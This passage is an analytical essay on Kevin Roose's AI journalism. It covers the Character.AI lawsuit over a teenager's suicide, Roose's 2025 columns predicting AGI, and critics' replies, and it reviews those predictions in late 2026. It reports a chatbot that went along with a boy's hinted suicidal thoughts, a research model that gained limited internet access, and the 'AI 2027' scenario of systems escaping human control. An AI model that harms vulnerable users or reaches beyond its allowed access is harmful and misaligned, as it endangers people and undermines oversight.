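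A year later, The New York Times Magazine published a longer investigation, *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025). Barron reported that the character tried to dissuade Sewell when he mentioned suicide outright but went along with him when he only hinted at it. He attributed this to how heavily a model's replies depend on the exact words it receives. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had earlier built a chatbot at Google. Former Google employees told Barron that their team had struggled with the same problem, finding plain statements easy to handle and hints very hard.

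Character.AI told Roose it would expand the list of terms that trigger the crisis-line message for minors, but this remedy looks inadequate because a list of terms is likely to miss a hint. The company also promised a notice after an hour's use and a clearer reminder that the characters are not real people. On the day Garcia sued, it announced a stricter model for users under 18. Until then, the app had accepted American users from the age of 13 without parental controls or any safety features specific to minors. Roose closed the column with the number of the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, 988, which people can call or text.

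Roose also reported the objection that such lawsuits are a "moral panic" based on shaky evidence, or a way for lawyers to make money. He partly agreed, writing of a "doom-industrial complex" forming around AI and social media. Bergman, who used to bring asbestos cases, replied that Character.AI was a defective product and that releasing it was like releasing asbestos fibres in the streets. He was assuming what he needed to prove. Researchers established the harm of asbestos by studying large numbers of exposed people, whereas Roose wrote that claims about companion apps' effects on mental health were largely unproven. But the critics' objection doesn't defeat the case either, because a company can have a duty to check ages, or to respond properly when a child mentions suicide, whether or not chatbots have made teenagers in general more depressed.

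### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Barron notes that parents had lost similar suits over an Ozzy Osbourne song, Dungeons & Dragons and the video game Mortal Kombat. Media companies often win such cases by arguing that their work is protected speech, and Character.AI tried the same defence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Because the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, it had to assume that her factual allegations were true, and it made no finding about why Sewell died.

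The court accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, because the defendants had relied on analogies with video games and social media without explaining why they applied. It also ruled that the app counted as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for her claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. It dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In its summary of the case, the free speech group FIRE called the court's treatment of the First Amendment "cursory".

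Roose wrote in his column that Sewell knew the character was not a real person, but gave no basis for saying so. Garcia's complaint contradicts him, alleging that her son was too immature to understand this. The court cited that allegation when it allowed her claim of deceptive practices to go ahead.

The judge had set a trial for November 2026, but in January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle, so no jury weighed the evidence. The Associated Press (2026) reported that they were also settling suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case. In late February the settlement was still pending, and lawyers were disputing fees. The case ended without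 an appeal court deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech.

In testimony submitted to the Senate in September 2025, Garcia (2025) objected, among other things, to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". In October California enacted Senate Bill 243, which requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. That autumn Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats, a much bigger step than the hourly notice it had promised a year earlier.

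Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Reuters' *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued the company over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm, and Pennsylvania sued it over chatbots that allegedly posed as doctors. The chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported, so the lawsuits were probably one cause among several.

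In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million, as the platform's buyer. The buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. The company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, which generally means that people with claims against it must seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the new owner.

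### One boy and sixteen thousand young people

When Roose wrote in October 2024 that attachment to chatbots was becoming common, he had little data on how common. Gallup has since surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. As 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026), 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

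The link with loneliness fits Garcia's account of a chatbot drawing her son away from other people, but it fits equally well if lonely people seek out chatbots or if something else, such as trouble at school, causes both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers over time, or ask a randomly chosen group to stop using companions and compare them with the rest. Gallup's respondents were also all older than Sewell. In a Common Sense Media survey of American children, which OPB reported in October 2026, nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion.

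Roose and Barron found in one boy's messages that a chatbot could discourage explicit talk of suicide but miss the same thought expressed indirectly. A survey of this kind would not have uncovered that fault, and engineers can test for it and work on it without knowing how many people it has hurt. But more than 20 million people were using Character.AI when Roose wrote, and Sewell's messages are not enough to establish how many of them the app harmed or helped, or whether he would have lived without it. Similarly, the employee's 20 percent estimate is evidence of what someone at Anthropic believed in 2023, but the chance of catastrophe has to be argued from other evidence.

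## The 2025 columns arguing that AGI is near

After reporting on Sewell Setzer and a chatbot that people were already using, Roose turned to systems that nobody had built yet. *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, published on March 14, 2025, argued that the public should prepare for them. The column is also known as "Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I.," a headline that borrows a Silicon Valley catchphrase. According to MIT Technology Review, people say that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings.

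### Eight beliefs and one prediction

The column opens with eight statements of belief. In one, Roose predicted that at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 but possibly in 2025. He expected people to argue about whether the system was "real" AGI, but thought these arguments "mostly won't matter", because humans would be losing their "monopoly on human-level intelligence" either way.

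The other beliefs are mostly judgments. Roose thought AI had begun to surpass humans in fields such as maths, coding and medical diagnosis. He expected it to generate trillions of dollars over the next decade and shift power towards the countries that controlled it. He thought no level of government had a realistic plan. He also thought "hardened" sceptics, who dismissed AGI as a fantasy, were wrong and were giving people a false sense of security.

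His claim about AI surpassing humans went beyond his evidence. He cited nothing to support it for medical diagnosis, and his evidence for maths was that specialised models had scored like medallists at the International Math Olympiad, a contest for school students.

### Insiders, test scores and the cost of preparing

Roose gave three reasons for his view, the first being that people inside the industry were alarmed. When he covered social media in 2010, nobody at Twitter or Pinterest was warning that their apps could cause chaos, but now the people building AI were among the most worried about how fast it was advancing. Altman had written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Hassabis had said AGI was probably "three to five years away". In February 2025 Amodei told Roose that the world was a year or two from having a very large number of AI systems "much smarter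 than humans at almost everything".

These forecasts differ more than they seem to. Altman gave no date, Hassabis's range runs from about 2028 to 2030, and Amodei's ends in February 2027. Insiders see models before the public does, so their opinions carry some weight. But people who think AGI is near are also more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it, so opinion inside the labs partly reflects who chose to work there.

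Roose's second reason was that the models were visibly improving. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9 percent on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American school students. o1, released several months later, scored 74 percent. o1 is a "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

The jump was real, but it came in the kind of task that suits this method best. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark huge numbers of attempts. Nobody can mark a business strategy or a difficult conversation with an employee as easily, and the score is weak evidence of how well a model would handle either.

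Roose also relied on software engineers who told him that AI now did most of their coding. Jared Friedman, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that a quarter of its current start-ups were using AI to write nearly all their code. Y Combinator has invested in those start-ups, and the figure doesn't measure the code's quality, but Roose was right that programmers' habits had changed quickly.

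Finally, he argued that preparing too early would do little harm, because most of the advice he had heard was for things worth doing anyway, such as modernising the power grid, strengthening cybersecurity and teaching people about AI. This is his best argument, because it holds even if the forecasts are wrong. His suggestion that schools put social and emotional development ahead of "soon-to-be-obsolete technical skills" is an exception, because if those skills stay useful, pupils who missed them will be worse off.

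Roose wrote that he could be wrong about the timing, that shortages of energy or chips might slow progress, and that AGI might need new breakthroughs. He thought people should start preparing now even if AGI came in 2036 rather than 2026. MIT Technology Review complained later in 2025 that believers in AGI always move the date when a prediction fails, as some did after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that summer. Roose's ten-year allowance is open to the same complaint, but he made it in advance, and advice to prepare shouldn't depend on knowing the exact year.

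### The forecast for 2027 and the graduates

Roose's *This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead* (April 2025) covers "AI 2027", a scenario by a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, AI systems learn to do the work of programmers, then of AI researchers, and each generation speeds up the next until the systems escape human control. Roose relied mainly on the scenario and his interviews with the forecasters. He doubted that AI systems with superhuman programming skills would automatically acquire all the other skills that general intelligence requires. He also quoted Ali Farhadi of the Allen Institute for AI, who did not think the forecast had a scientific basis. In May, the Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

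Roose had firmer data for *For Some Recent Graduates, the A.I. Job Apocalypse May Already Be Here* (May 2025). Unemployment among recent American college graduates had reached 5.8 percent, and the research firm Oxford Economics had found it concentrated in technical fields, where AI had improved fastest. Executives told him that they were hiring fewer junior staff because AI could do the work. Roose acknowledged that technology companies were also cutting back on hiring for other reasons. Executives who hired too many people in 2021 may also prefer to attribute the cutback to AI. The unemployment figures did not measure how much AI had contributed.

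### The case against the word AGI

Max Read, a technology critic who writes the newsletter Read Max, answered Roose and his Times colleague Ezra Klein in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025). He objected to the term AGI, though he did not deny that AI was powerful. He argued that the term has no widely accepted, measurable definition, and that it encourages people to imagine a single moment when the machine wakes up, as in *Frankenstein*, although companies and governments adopt AI gradually.

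Read also pointed out that a journalist who reports that AGI is coming helps AI companies raise money. OpenAI had a particular interest in the term at the time, because its contract with Microsoft let it end the relationship once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. Read argued that reporters could describe what AI does without adopting the industry's language. He wanted someone who believed in AI to explain why it would succeed where crypto had not.

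The history of the term supports him. MIT Technology Review reports that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it in the 2000s as the title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Legg recalled that he "didn't have an especially clear definition" and was thinking of a field of study rather than something someone might build.

Albert Burneko was much harsher. On June 17, 2025, Roose wrote on Bluesky that nobody can be a serious critic of AI "if you're in denial about how useful it is". In Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose*, published the next day, Burneko accused him of treating all his critics as if they denied that AI had any uses. He noted that Roose had also been enthusiastic about cryptocurrency. Burneko's theory was that Roose bets on whoever is rich and powerful enough to win, and expects their victory to prove him right.

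Burneko couldn't know Roose's motives, and his theory isn't evidence about what AI can do. But he was right that winning does not settle an argument about harm, since AI companies could grow rich by replacing illustrators and still have wronged them. Roose's record on crypto is also a fair reason to treat his enthusiasm with caution, but it doesn't justify ignoring test results that other people produced.

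*Large Language Muddle*, an essay by the editors of the literary magazine n+1, addressed the question of inevitability in autumn 2025. It does not mention Roose, but it criticizes writers who begin by doubting AI, try a chatbot, are impressed, and end in resignation. Roose's column follows a similar path, from "I used to scoff" to a call to prepare. The essay argues that "marketing is not destiny" and cites the 2023 Hollywood writers' contract, which bars studios from replacing writers with AI or making them use it. The contract shows that people can bargain over how employers use a technology even if they can't stop its development. The essay weakens its case by also predicting that AI's improvement, "already slowing", would stall.

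### Roose's replies and his independent experts

Roose answered some of this in a 2025 conversation with Newton in the Times. The teacher and blogger Peter Greene quotes it at length in Curmudgucation's *AI, Facing the Dark, and Human Sparknotes*. Roose compared people who call AI useless to an antinuclear movement "that didn't admit fission was real". He argued that you have to see what a dangerous thing can do before you can oppose it. He also called hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up, "basically a skill issue" that users could overcome with practice. He thought the fair comparison was with a smart human rather than perfection.

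The nuclear comparison works against anyone who thinks AI does nothing, but it doesn't answer Read, who had said that reporters could drop the term AGI and still call the technology powerful. Greene similarly said that he doesn't think chatbots reason but doesn't expect them to disappear. He added that people need to know a subject to catch a chatbot's errors, and they may never learn it if they rely on chatbots from the start.

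A producer for Hard Fork asked one of Roose's critics, who wrote *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against*, for a short critique of the show so that Roose and his co-host could respond on air.

In his March column, Roose had already granted that AI executives might exaggerate for profit, but argued that "credible independent voices" also expected AGI soon. He named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. By then Hinton had left Google, Bengio was a university professor and Buchanan had left the White House, so none of them was selling an AI model.

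Roose quoted none of the three and gave no dates for their forecasts, writing only that they were "saying similar things". In 2023 Hinton and Bengio had each published an estimate that AI would surpass humans in 5 to 20 years, or 2028 at the earliest. They may have shortened their estimates by 2025, but readers could not tell from the column.

Experts who take no money from AI companies can also still depend on them for information. If ten experts study the same test results and talk to the same engineers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten separate findings. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods behind these systems and can judge them independently. Buchanan's independence is more doubtful, because a White House adviser learns about unreleased models largely from the companies that make them. Klein, who had just interviewed Buchanan, said people from AI labs and government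 kept bringing him the same message. Another of Roose's sources, the "independent" policy researcher Miles Brundage, had left OpenAI only the year before.

The experts Roose cites expect AGI soon without being paid to say so, but they give little independent support for any particular date.

### The predictions in December 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "I think we're there." Brockman left readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Fried (2026) used in her Axios headline. Roose had therefore predicted the claim correctly, and it came within the two years he thought most likely.

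Brockman was cautious when asked whether Astra could signal the arrival of AGI, saying, "I think it might be about this model," according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Brockman also said that the term no longer triggered any contract provisions, so the incentive Read had identified in the Microsoft deal was gone. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

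The prediction was also easier to fulfil than it looks. Read thought that companies profit from talk of AGI and that nobody can test whether they have built it. If so, a company would probably announce AGI sooner or later, whatever its model could do. Brockman's statement therefore fits Read's account as well as Roose's, and what the models can do is a better test of the two accounts.

Roose was half right that definitions would not matter. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared Brockman's words with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. A model might meet only one of these definitions, and someone worried about losing a job would care which. But Astra's release did not depend on either. OpenAI added safeguards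 because the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a specific ability that people can test. This supports Roose's view that the argument over "real" AGI would be a distraction and, equally, Read's advice to drop the word.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had suggested a month earlier in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) that society might already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it. His view is close to Read's picture of gradual change, although it comes from inside the company.

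AI has advanced well beyond the school contests Roose cited. International Business Times reports that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Roose was right that AI had not reached a plateau, and n+1 was wrong to forecast a stall.

AI also does some AI research, which is the central step in the "AI 2027" scenario. OpenAI used other models to supervise Astra's training, although that alone doesn't show how much faster the work went.

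Robert Wiblin's review of the year's evidence, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, found that models still struggle with messy, complex tasks in the real world. Researchers have tested them by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and a shop, where they must deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considers the gap between models' performance on clean and messy tasks one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Amodei's forecast of AI "much smarter than humans at almost everything" has two months left, and the evidence so far does not support the claim of "almost everything".

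Even rapid progress in AI may change the economy slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that AI was comparable to electricity or the internet, and that its effects would depend on how fast people and organisations adapted to it. They had earlier written *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, so their comparison of AI to electricity is strong evidence against the sceptics Roose called hardened. Their argument also counts against his suggestion that AGI's arrival would be the decisive event.

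It is too early to judge Roose's prediction that AI would generate trillions of dollars or his claim about military and political power, because he gave both a decade to come true. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow effects in the first two years would not refute either one.

Roose's prediction that leading AI companies were unlikely to "pump the brakes voluntarily" has failed, though only narrowly. OpenAI was already slowing parts of its development when Astra came out, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause was short, and OpenAI had released a stronger model by mid-November.

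His complaint about governments has held up better. Constantin notes that the American review of Astra before its release was voluntary, and that the European Commission can use its evaluation powers only once a model is on the market.

### Roose in autumn 2026

By the time OpenAI announced the AGI era, Roose had left the Times and was about to publish *The AGI Chronicles*. The book draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it relies on industry sources even more than the column did. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) notes that the book reminds readers that technology billionaires had been fighting over the danger of rogue AI for a decade or more. By November, when Roose discussed the year with David Remnick in WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*, Anthropic had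 gone public and become one of the largest companies in the world.

Roose's language about AI had become darker by October 1, when he said in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths." He has also become more modest about his March 2025 column, in which he told readers that AGI claims were coming "very soon" and that hardened sceptics were wrong. On his website, he now describes the column as "Why I think we should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously."
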